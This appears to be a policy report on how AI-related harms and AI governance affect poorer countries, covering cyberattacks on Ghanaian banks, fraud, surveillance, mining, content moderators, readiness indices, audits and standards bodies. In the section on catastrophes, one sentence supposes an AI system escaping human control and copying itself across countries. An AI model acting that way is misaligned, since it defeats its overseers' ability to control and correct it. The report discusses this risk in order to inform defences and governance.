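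If one person can now do the work of a team, criminals may start to attack targets that weren't worth the effort before. Suppose breaking into a small country's land registry would earn a criminal $20,000. Nobody would spend $50,000 on specialists to do it, but the attack becomes profitable if AI cuts the cost to $5,000. Poorer countries would then lose some of the protection that came from having little to steal. This is an inference from one well-documented case, and AI also makes rich targets cheaper to attack.

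In late November 2026, cyberattacks disrupted mobile banking in Ghana. Transfers between banks, and between bank accounts and mobile money wallets, were still partly offline nearly a week later, according to *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The affected channels normally handle about $7.7 billion of payments a month. The Bank of Ghana limited how much people could withdraw or send, and said the attackers hadn't reached customers' deposits. The harm therefore came mostly from the delay, which is hard on a trader who keeps all her money on her phone.

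AI's role in the cyberattacks on Ghanaian banks is less certain than its role in Mexico. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) reports that the central bank blamed "agent swarm" attacks. An agent swarm is a group of AI agents working together. But The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) notes that the central bank had not confirmed that the attackers used AI.

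Ghana's losses were already rising. The country's Cyber Security Authority recorded 4,938 incidents and losses of GH¢209.7 million (about $18 million) in the first nine months of 2026, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026). The figures for 2025 were 4,604 incidents and GH¢22.5 million. Incidents rose by only 7%, but the average loss per incident rose almost ninefold. A few very large thefts or fuller reporting of losses by victims could explain this.

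Rich countries suffered similar attacks that month. On 25 November, Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system. Deccan Chronicle's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026) describes the breach as AI-enabled.

### Whether poorer countries suffer more from cyberattacks

Most recorded cyberattacks happen in high-income countries. Vergara Cobos and colleagues used news reports in 98 languages to build a database of about 27,800 incidents between 2017 and 2022, and found that 69.5% were in high-income countries. These countries have about a sixth of the world's people, so they had roughly 11 times as many recorded incidents per person as the rest of the world.

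Underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book, estimates that more than 40% of cyber incidents go unreported. Even if 40% were unreported and all of those had happened in poorer countries, rich countries would still have had more than three times as many incidents per person.

The evidence on severity is weaker. In a smaller database of about 11,000 incidents, Vergara Cobos and colleagues found that a 1% rise in incidents was associated with a 0.014% fall in GDP per person in low- and middle-income countries. At that rate, a country where incidents doubled would have GDP per person about 1% lower. The link was statistically significant in poorer countries but not in rich ones, where the estimate was 0.009%, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the link differs between the groups. In the larger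 database, the link in poorer countries was not significant either. The researchers treat the result as a correlation, because a struggling economy might attract attacks or spend less on preventing them.

Attackers' motives also differ between rich and poorer countries. Money was the motive for 60% of recorded incidents in rich countries and 30% in poorer ones, where protest, espionage and sabotage were more common. Government bodies were the target in 35% of incidents in poorer countries, compared with 15% in rich ones. An attack meant to stop a government from working can do a lot of damage even if the attacker earns nothing from it.

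Estimates of total losses are so poor that some are internally inconsistent. One widely repeated estimate of Africa's losses to cybercrime in 2021 gives both a dollar sum and a share of GDP, but the share implies a loss almost 70 times the sum. Wiaterek and colleagues use the estimate, as does *Elevating Africa's Cyber Resilience*, by Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights. A University of Pretoria economist called the estimate "clearly a typo or mistake" in Dark Reading's *Africa's Economies Feel Pain of Cybersecurity Deficit*, which puts the true cost at no more than about 0.3% of GDP a year. Ndunyu (2025) reports an estimate of $5 billion, or 0.18% of GDP. By either of these lower figures, Costa Rica lost a much larger share of its income in eight weeks than Africa loses in a typical year.

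### Fraud and election deception

Fraud reaches far more people than attacks on governments do. Reported losses to cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, according to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of police and other agencies in 36 countries. Unlike in Ghana, the average loss stayed at about $5,500, because the number of identified victims also rose, from 35,000 to 87,000.

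Some thefts are too small to stand out in these totals. In Kenya, criminals obtained about 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025, which let them take over other people's phone numbers and steal an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets. That is about $31 per card, but losing that much could leave a poor family without food money for the week. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster, but many mobile money users have no such protection.

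AI's contribution is harder to establish. According to INTERPOL, AI enabled 55% of the cybercrimes that surveyed countries reported (ITWeb Africa, *AI transforms Africa's cybercrime economy*, 2026). That share might include crimes in which someone only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the crimes would not have happened without AI. AI's role is clearer in some individual cases, such as when fraudsters used deepfake videos of national leaders to promote fake trading platforms.

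Some of the people who commit fraud are also victims, because criminals in some scam centres hold them captive and force them to defraud others. INTERPOL found that 72% of the responding countries had scam centres, although some described them as only slightly present.

Campaigns and their opponents have also used AI in elections. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a political party circulated an AI-generated video of Suharto, the former president, who had died in 2008. It is much harder to show that such uses changed how people voted. Deception may do more harm where few independent journalists can check a recording, and AI models' weak safeguards in some languages may make it easier to produce. Both are plausible inferences, but rich countries are exposed too. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio recording seemed to capture a party leader discussing how to rig the vote.

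### State surveillance

Governments can use AI to identify people from camera footage, monitor social media and search private messages. Rethink Priorities argues that this makes it cheaper to suppress dissent than to win support with schools and roads. Surveillance might also stop protests before they begin, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home. Governments that can't develop these tools themselves can buy them from abroad.

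Parts of this argument are supported by good evidence. In 2020, Ugandan police said they had used facial recognition cameras supplied by the Chinese company Huawei to help find people who had taken part in protests. *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of local governments in China by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that unrest led these governments to buy more facial recognition, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Rethink Priorities' larger claim, that surveillance will make governments neglect economic growth, is still an inference. China's police also have far more staff and better records than Uganda's, so the same cameras may be less effective in Uganda.

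Rich countries also use these systems, but their citizens may find it easier to stop misuse. In 2020, a British appeal court ruled in a case brought by one man that a Welsh police force had used facial recognition unlawfully. A Ugandan protester is less likely to win such a case and has more to fear from bringing it. This disadvantage comes more from weak courts than from low income, and citizens of some poor democracies are better able to stop misuse than those of some rich autocracies.

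### Cobalt in Congo and rare earths in Myanmar

AI could also harm people in countries that mine the materials for its hardware. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt but is still one of the poorest countries. Researchers and journalists have documented child labour, fatal collapses and pollution at its mines. Rethink Priorities expects AI to increase demand for such minerals and so worsen the "resource curse", in which rulers who can live off mining revenue have less need to govern well.

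The harm from mining is well documented, but there is little good evidence of how much of it is due to AI. Most cobalt goes into batteries, especially for electric cars and phones. If AI accounted for, say, 2% of demand, doubling its use of cobalt would raise total demand by only 2%. In February 2025, in the middle of the AI boom, Congo suspended cobalt exports because a glut had pushed the price very low, so AI clearly hadn't made cobalt scarce by then.

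In Myanmar, rare earth mining expanded after the 2021 military coup. Rethink Priorities attributes this to Chinese demand for semiconductors and reports that the revenue passed through militias and helped finance the regime. However, the most valuable metals from these mines go mainly into magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and other machines. An armed group that opposes the regime captured the main mining area in late 2024, so some of the money now goes to the regime's opponents. AI companies buy equipment that contains these metals, but nobody has measured how much of the mining they cause.

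### Data labellers and content moderators

Some of the best-documented harm is to people who make AI and social media safer. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers at the contractor Sama had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. People around the world benefit from the filter, but much of the distress caused by the labelling fell on a small group of workers in Nairobi.

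In 2023, 185 Facebook moderators whom Sama had employed in the same city sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and its contractors over their dismissal. According to court filings from December 2024, a Kenyan psychiatrist assessed 144 who volunteered, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder and judged 81% of the cases severe. Volunteers in a lawsuit may be more unwell than their colleagues, and the assessment had no comparison group. These workers were also moderating a social network, so the figures don't measure how common the disorder is among people who label data for AI.

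American moderators also saw disturbing material and suffered in similar ways, but they received compensation sooner. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators in the United States. Moderators in Kenya first had to establish that they could sue at all. Meta argued that the Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and the Court of Appeal rejected that argument only in September 2024, more than two years after the first moderator sued.

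### Unequal effects of a catastrophe

Almost everyone would be exposed to the worst AI disasters. An engineered virus would cross borders, and a system that escaped human control could copy itself onto computers in any country. But a government in Malawi or Bolivia can do very little to make such a disaster less likely, so most of its choices are about how to limit the damage and recover.

If a catastrophe killed everyone, it would be equally severe everywhere, and no country would recover. Most of the dead would be in low- and middle-income countries, but only because most people live there. A country's income would matter much more in a disaster that people could survive.

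Poorer countries have fewer doctors and hospital beds to cope with a pandemic, and they might again wait longer for vaccines. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a flu pandemic like that of 1918 would kill 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. Younger populations would help against a disease that mainly kills the old, as COVID-19 did. The median age is about 15 in Niger and about 48 in Italy. But a young population would be no advantage against a virus like the 1918 flu, which killed many young adults.

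An attack that shut down ports, banks and power grids would have more mixed effects. A country that relies on a few suppliers for its food imports could go hungry if trade stopped. Before 2022, for example, Somalia bought at least 90% of its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine. People who grow most of their own food and have no electricity at home would lose less at first than people in a city like London. But their hospitals still need imported medicines, and Ghana's experience suggests a failure of digital payments can cause serious problems in a lower-middle-income country. Rich countries would probably restore their systems sooner because they have more engineers, spare equipment and money, so an isolated farming region might suffer less than a city like London in the first week but more after six months.

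### What incident records leave out

Researchers often build incident databases from news reports, so the databases miss harms that no journalist covers or that are reported only in languages the researchers don't search. Vergara Cobos and colleagues compared their 98-language database of cyberattacks with one that relied heavily on English sources. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 30.5% of the incidents in the multilingual database but 23.8% in the other, which had no incidents for 66% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither database is specific to AI, but records of AI incidents that rely on the news have the same weakness.

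Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that has a single entry for INTERPOL's finding about AI-linked crime across Africa, *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (OECD, 2026). Another entry covers the theft of data from the Mexican government, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (OECD, 2026). Counting entries gives a crime wave with tens of thousands of victims the same weight as one hacker's campaign.

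Security companies' data have a different bias, because their software detects attacks only where customers have installed it. One company, TrendAI, recorded 92% of its African ransomware detections in South Africa. It also recorded almost three times as many in Cabo Verde as in Nigeria, although Cabo Verde, with about half a million people to Nigeria's well over 200 million, is unlikely to be the bigger target.

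Many victims never tell the authorities. In INTERPOL's survey, 89% of respondents described underreporting as a problem, and the reasons included fear for the victim's reputation and the lack of a formal way to report. INTERPOL lists only five African countries that require victims to disclose a breach within a fixed time: Ghana within 24 hours, and Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa within 72. A country that introduces such a rule may appear to become more dangerous only because more breaches are recorded.

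AI incidents are even easier to miss, because somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. A farmer who loses a crop after following a chatbot's advice may blame the weather, and a protester may never learn that software identified her in a crowd. A low count of AI incidents in Chad is therefore very weak evidence that AI has done little harm there.

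## How ready poorer countries are to take part

Governance readiness is the extent to which a country has the laws, institutions, skills and procedures to deal with frontier AI risks. For example, a government needs people to collect reports of AI failures so it can learn how often they happen, people who can test a system before a ministry buys it, and a team that will act when another country warns of an attack. Several organisations score countries on AI, but most measure readiness to adopt it, and a country can be ready to adopt AI without being able to deal with a dangerous model.

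### The World Internet Conference's assessment

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November, is the most direct measure of readiness for frontier risks. It assesses 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The three researchers who led the assessment work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei and from organisations such as UNESCO and Smart Africa, but Chinese research institutions and the conference's staff wrote the report.

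The researchers searched public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They counted only laws and institutions in place by 31 August 2026. From the answers, they graded each country on 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. The top two of the five grades mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers gave no overall scores and asked readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

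| Capability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring for new risks | About two-thirds |
| Coordinating and regulating through dedicated bodies | More than half |
| Taking part in international bodies | More than half |
| Researching and modelling risks | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
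| Red teaming and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Less than 30% |
| Collecting reports of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how AI systems are deployed | About a fifth |

Poorer countries are further along in setting up institutions than in testing AI systems. A government can appoint a coordinating body fairly quickly, but Qiao and colleagues point out that safety research and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) depend on specialist teams, tools and steady funding. About 16 of the 24 countries monitor for new AI risks, but only about six have a stable way to collect reports from people who see failures happen. The lack of reporting channels may be one of the cheaper gaps to close, because a channel costs much less than a testing laboratory.

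High-income countries were by far the best prepared overall. Upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the group below them. The upper-middle-income group includes China, which has detailed rules on generative AI and on labelling AI-made content. The other seven members (Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam) are therefore probably less prepared than the group as a whole.

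### How little the assessment covers the poorest countries

The lower-middle- and low-income group has only three members: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The institutions area has four indicators, so the group received 12 grades in it. A result of 33% would mean four of those 12 grades, and changing one grade would move the result by about eight percentage points.

India accounts for a third of those grades, although its technology industry makes it very different from Chad or Malawi. The researchers also chose countries partly by how much public information was available, which probably favoured better-organised governments. The similarity between the two lower groups may be real for these 11 countries, but it is weak evidence about the dozens of poorer countries that nobody assessed.

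Some of the grading rules also work against countries that don't build AI. The questions cover companies' transparency reports, red-team results for particular models, and whether foreign developers use a country's safety tests. Ethiopia has no frontier developer that could publish such reports. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy. General cybersecurity and data-protection laws count only if they mention AI, so a government that would prosecute AI fraud under an ordinary computer-crime law gets no credit for it. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, and they are more likely to find none where official websites are out of date.

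### What the other measures count

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 countries from 0 to 1, using data from 2023. It has four equally weighted parts: digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics (Mandon 2025, *Beyond the AI Divide*, World Bank). Each part contributes up to 0.25, so a country that scored nothing for regulation and ethics could still reach 0.75.

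Mandon used the index to look for countries that do better than expected. They had to score above the average and the median for their income group, and above what the complexity of their exports and research would predict. Among low- and lower-middle-income countries, Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Vietnam met these criteria. Their scores for regulation and ethics were one of the main reasons, which is encouraging because rules cost much less than data centres. But the index measures how smoothly a country could adopt AI, so these results don't show that any of these countries could handle an attack by AI agents.

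The *Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, assesses how well governments can adopt and govern AI. Countries differed mainly in governance, data and skills, according to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*. Oxford Insights changed its central question for this edition, so a country's rank may have moved since 2024 without any change in the country.

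Surveys show that many public servants already use AI. Apolitical (2026), which trains public servants, surveyed nearly 5,000 of them in 2025. It found that 76% used generative AI, but only 26% of those who design and deliver AI systems were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI. Only 41% of leaders said their organisation had a plan for buying AI. ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a separate survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa. More than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their government used it effectively.

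Both results should be treated cautiously. Apolitical's respondents came from 26 countries and took a free online check, and people who choose to do that probably use AI more than their colleagues do. Google sponsored the second survey, and its charitable arm supports the programme behind the first. Neither headline figure separates ministries in richer countries, such as Singapore, from those in poorer ones, such as Malawi.

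Two other indices come closer to measuring safety. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from Yi Zeng's group in Beijing, scored 40 countries on measures such as safety papers, patents, institutions, laws and signatures on international statements. Zeng also co-led the 24-country assessment, so the two are not fully independent. The 2025 index has a separate part for existential safety, meaning plans to stop AI from threatening humanity's survival, and found that no government had such a plan. The remaining marks in that part came from grades given to six leading companies in the United States, Britain and China, so the other 37 countries could not earn them.

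The Global Index on Responsible AI takes human rights as its starting point. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the second edition in 2026. It hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to gather evidence up to September 2025 (*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*).

| Measure | Countries | What it mainly measures | Frontier risks? |
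|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | 24 | Rules, institutions and recorded actions on AI risks | Yes |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 | Safety research, institutions, laws and diplomacy | Partly |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 135 | Rules that protect people's rights, and their implementation | Very little |
| IMF index | 174 | Conditions for adopting AI | No |
| Apolitical | 26 | Public servants' use of AI and their skills | No |

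None of these measures tests readiness in practice. Costa Rica's losses in 2022 depended heavily on how long its services were down, but no index estimates how long a government would take to restore services after an attack. Qiao and colleagues come closest, but they record only whether a country has held emergency exercises with AI scenarios.

### Where the rankings disagree

A country can be near the top of one index and near the bottom of another.

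| Country | *Global Index for AI Safety* (out of 100) | Global Index on Responsible AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 | 53.3 |
| China | 72.7 | 43.6 |
| Brazil | 26.0 | 63.3 |
| Norway | 22.8 | 74.7 |
| Nigeria | Not included | 45.9 |

Norway ranks 28th of 40 countries in the first index and first of 135 in the second. Its lack of an AI safety institute and relatively few AI safety papers lowered its score in the first index, but it has strong protections for people's rights. Nigeria scores higher than China in the second index. However, another index, unveiled in Shanghai in July 2026, ranked China second in the world, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

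The disagreement extends beyond these examples. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices in which the average correlations were only 33–47%, where 100% would be perfect agreement. A government or donor that uses one index to set spending priorities might choose quite different ones if it used another.

Some scores are also questionable. The *Global Index for AI Safety* ranked Argentina 13th, just above Italy and India, and listed its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution. Argentina's security ministry created that unit in 2024 to use AI in policing, including to predict crimes. People who worry about state surveillance might consider the unit a risk.

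### Rules on paper

Critics say that governments can raise their scores on readiness indices by publishing documents, whether or not they act on them. The Global Index on Responsible AI supports this concern. Where governments had a relevant law, policy or strategy, it found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. In the Global South, 78% of these frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

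Poorer countries have still made progress. Since the first edition, the average number of topics that national frameworks cover has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. That is growth of 88% in the South and 35% in the North, although the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. In Africa, about 66% of frameworks on labour and skills showed signs of implementation, compared with 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Running a training course is probably easier than enforcing a rule, particularly one that applies to the government itself. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries.

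Index makers have partly answered this criticism. Under Qiao and colleagues' rules, a law with no regulatory action behind it can earn no better than the third-best grade. The second-best grade still requires little, since one binding AI rule for a single industry and one official meeting with a company about its product would be enough. The UN Development Programme avoids scores. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on assessments of 26 countries to describe how governments and markets are adopting AI, without ranking the countries.

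Counting documents is also useful because a regulator without legal powers can't fine a company or demand its records, however skilled its staff are. The lack of a law is therefore a fairly good sign that a government would struggle to act, even though having one is poor evidence that people are safe.

### What households experience

Albayaydh and Flechais make a different criticism, which would apply even if every government enforced its rules. They studied the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, a method that assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors grade a country's institutions after holding workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, so they are unlikely to hear from anyone who has never heard of the regulator.

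Albayaydh and Flechais use Jordan as their main example. It has a data-protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker in Amman may still not know that the camera in the living room sends video to her employer's phone. If she objected, she might not know where to complain, and she would risk her job by complaining. Albayaydh and Flechais say people like her go unprotected because they can't understand the rules, have little power within the household, and have no practical way to get a remedy. Cost and poor internet access are a fourth barrier.

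They accept that the model's designers reasonably chose to assess institutions, and they propose adding four inexpensive household indicators to the model rather than replacing it. Such indicators matter more for some dangers than for others. A family doesn't need to know which agency protects the power grid from AI agents, as long as the agency does its job. But a national fraud hotline is useless to people who don't know it exists. In a South African survey of 3,095 people, about two-thirds had a very limited understanding of what "AI" refers to, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Many of them would probably not recognise or report an AI incident.

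### Safety bodies and research groups

India has the most developed safety programme among the lower-middle-income countries. In January 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute, with a government hub coordinating work at universities and other partners. Projects under the national programme have included tools for auditing algorithms, reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. But the budget is small. When the government approved its national AI mission in 2024, it assigned about $2.5 million of the roughly $1.25 billion total (0.2%) to safe and trusted AI, compared with about 44% to computing power.

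Brazil's planned spending follows a similar pattern. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the country's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million. But Brazil can also use its existing regulators. In July 2024, its data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It let the company resume the next month only after Meta agreed to give users more information and an easier way to refuse. The authority needed legal powers and the willingness to use them, but it did not need to be able to test a frontier model.

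In February 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said his country was the only Global South member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Membership lets Kenyan officials take part in joint tests, such as the 2025 exercise that included Swahili, but they need technical staff at home to make full use of the results.

Much of the other expertise is in small research groups. Cecil Abungu, who led the 2023 and 2024 papers on why poorer countries should act on frontier risks, founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which trains African researchers to work on such risks. The Global Center on AI Governance, which has a team of 13, runs the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The hub studies both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. The Center's free online course on responsible AI initially had room for 200 people but admitted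 more than 1,000 because demand was so high.

These groups depend heavily on foreign money. The Canadian and British governments fund the African Hub and the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the Center has also received money from Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation. Donors have paid for research that African governments weren't funding. But a group could lose its staff when a grant ends, and it may find it awkward to criticise a company that pays for some of its work.

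### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Fifteen organisations, mostly from Africa, India and Latin America, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in New Delhi. Members include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). She argued that civil society groups could do some of the institutes' work, because they are close enough to the people using AI to notice harms that laboratory tests miss.

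The network planned five projects for its first year:

- Tests of how well AI models perform in several languages
- A classification of harms related to gender, to improve incident reports
- Guidance for governments that buy AI
- Better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
- Tests of whether AI tools help health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might find. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency.

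None of the five projects is about loss of control, so the network doesn't replace a frontier safety institute. It may also have to compete for money and attention. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose centre is a founding partner, pointed out at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.

### Everyday systems that nobody audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new safety institutes leave a large gap because governments designed them to test frontier models, while the systems already affecting poor people's lives are often much simpler. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

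Existing audits show what can go wrong. One Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for their risk of harm, based on 280 pieces of information. Auditors from Eticas, the organisation that published Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, found that the model mostly detected poverty. In Buenos Aires, officials could legally use a facial recognition system only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations found that they had searched for more than 15,000 other people.

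The count of fewer than 20 probably understates how much auditing takes place, because it leaves out unpublished work. Eticas completed three full audits in Latin America, but only one has appeared in full, an audit of a Brazilian system that predicts when hospital patients will get worse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard contrast the low count with the 524 firms that sell AI assurance in Britain, but the number of firms isn't directly comparable to the number of published audits. Because Eticas carries out audits, it would benefit if more organisations had to commission them.

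Frontier models are worth testing because a fault in one leading model may affect thousands of products, so finding it once protects a very large number of people. But no such test would have found the problem with the child-welfare scores. Supporters of frontier institutes can argue that health, welfare and data-protection regulators should handle everyday systems, but this works better in rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that those countries have other layers of scrutiny, and argue that most of the Global South doesn't. India's institute is a partial exception to their criticism because its programme includes auditing tools.

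They also reject the idea that poorer countries mainly lack skills, and expect auditors to appear once somebody requires audits and pays for them. Their own cases suggest that money and skills aren't enough. Eticas had both for the child-welfare audit, but the report has stayed unpublished since 2020. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access to it. An effective requirement would therefore have to cover access and publication as well as payment.

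Galdon Clavell and Magaard think development banks and charities are in the best position to require audits, because they finance many of the systems that would be audited. For example, a bank lending $50 million for a hospital system could reserve 0.5% of the loan, or $250,000, for an independent audit and make publishing the results a condition of the loan. The borrowing country wouldn't need a safety institute or a new law first. But this wouldn't cover systems that governments buy with their own money, including much of their surveillance technology. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups had to sue to get the facial recognition system examined.

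## Who sets the rules and standards

A country can train good auditors and still have no say in the standards they apply. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reports that 118 of the UN's 193 member states took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives, while seven countries took part in all of them. The figures date from September 2024, before the UN had a scientific panel on AI and before any poorer country had hosted a global AI summit.

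### What the count of 118 measures

The advisory body looked at seven texts from outside the UN and recorded which governments had endorsed them or, in one case, joined the drafting group. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the declarations of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. A country's membership in the European Union or the African Union did not count as involvement.

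| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

Only the seven G7 members took part in every text, because the texts included a G7 statement that no other country could join. Most of the other texts also required membership or an invitation, so the count reflects whom the organisers included more than which governments cared about AI. It may also overstate the influence of the 75 countries that took part in at least one text, since a government can sign a declaration without having influenced its wording.

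A new count would show wider participation. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, according to the South Centre. Only 75 had taken part in any of the seven earlier initiatives, so if all 92 are UN members, at least 17 of them come from the 118 that had taken part in none. The Council of Europe's convention has also gained signatories, including Canada and Japan in 2025 and Albania in 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. But GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* concludes that the convention's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. In 2025, ITU still judged that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance.

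These are the main places where governments, companies and experts now work on rules for AI:

| Venue | Who has a seat | What it can decide | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods that nobody has to follow | Joint tests and a guidance document |
| AI summits | Governments, companies and others that the host invites | Voluntary commitments | The New Delhi Declaration and company promises |
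| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Scientific findings | A preliminary report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, plus accredited organisations | Nothing binding | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Standards bodies | National bodies, governments or engineers | Technical standards | 117 AI standards by mid-2024 |
| China's cooperation organisation | 38 founding members | Decisions of its Council | A founding agreement |
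| White House accord | The US government and leading American companies | Voluntary company commitments | Deadlines for safety teams and audits |

### Kenya's place in the institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member below the high-income threshold, and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* described it as the first from Africa.

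In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain coordinates the network.

The network agrees on methods but has no power over AI developers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first guidance document, which advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. Members have added papers of their own. The French institute's paper on testing with limited resources may be the most useful for poorer countries. It recommends first asking what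 decision a test will inform, then running cheap tests and going further only if they find something.

Any country can use this advice, but outsiders have less access to the work behind it. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said it wanted countries "at all stages of development" to share the benefits of AI. Members planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which lets them decide what to share.

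Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, a year before the network first met, and an interim edition appeared in May 2024. Some papers mistakenly describe the report as the network's product, understandably, since the British institute provides the report's secretariat. The distinction matters to poorer countries because some governments outside the network, including those of India, Nigeria and Rwanda, have nominated people to the report's advisory panel.

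### Technical standards bodies

Standards bodies are open to many more countries. Each member country of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one national body. A draft ISO standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ITU's members are governments, while the engineering association IEEE works mainly through individual engineers and companies.

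An equal vote is less useful to a country that can't follow the drafting of standards. Experts write the drafts over months or years of meetings, and their employers usually pay for their time. The advisory body counted 3 AI standards from the main international bodies in 2018, 58 in 2022 and 101 in 2023. A ministry with four AI specialists could hardly have read the 43 that appeared in 2023, let alone proposed changes to them. According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel, told the Geneva dialogue that countries in the Global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting.

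Standards are voluntary at first, but they can become hard to avoid. Members of the World Trade Organization normally have to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. Ghana might therefore have to base a rule for chatbots on a test that nobody has tried in Twi.

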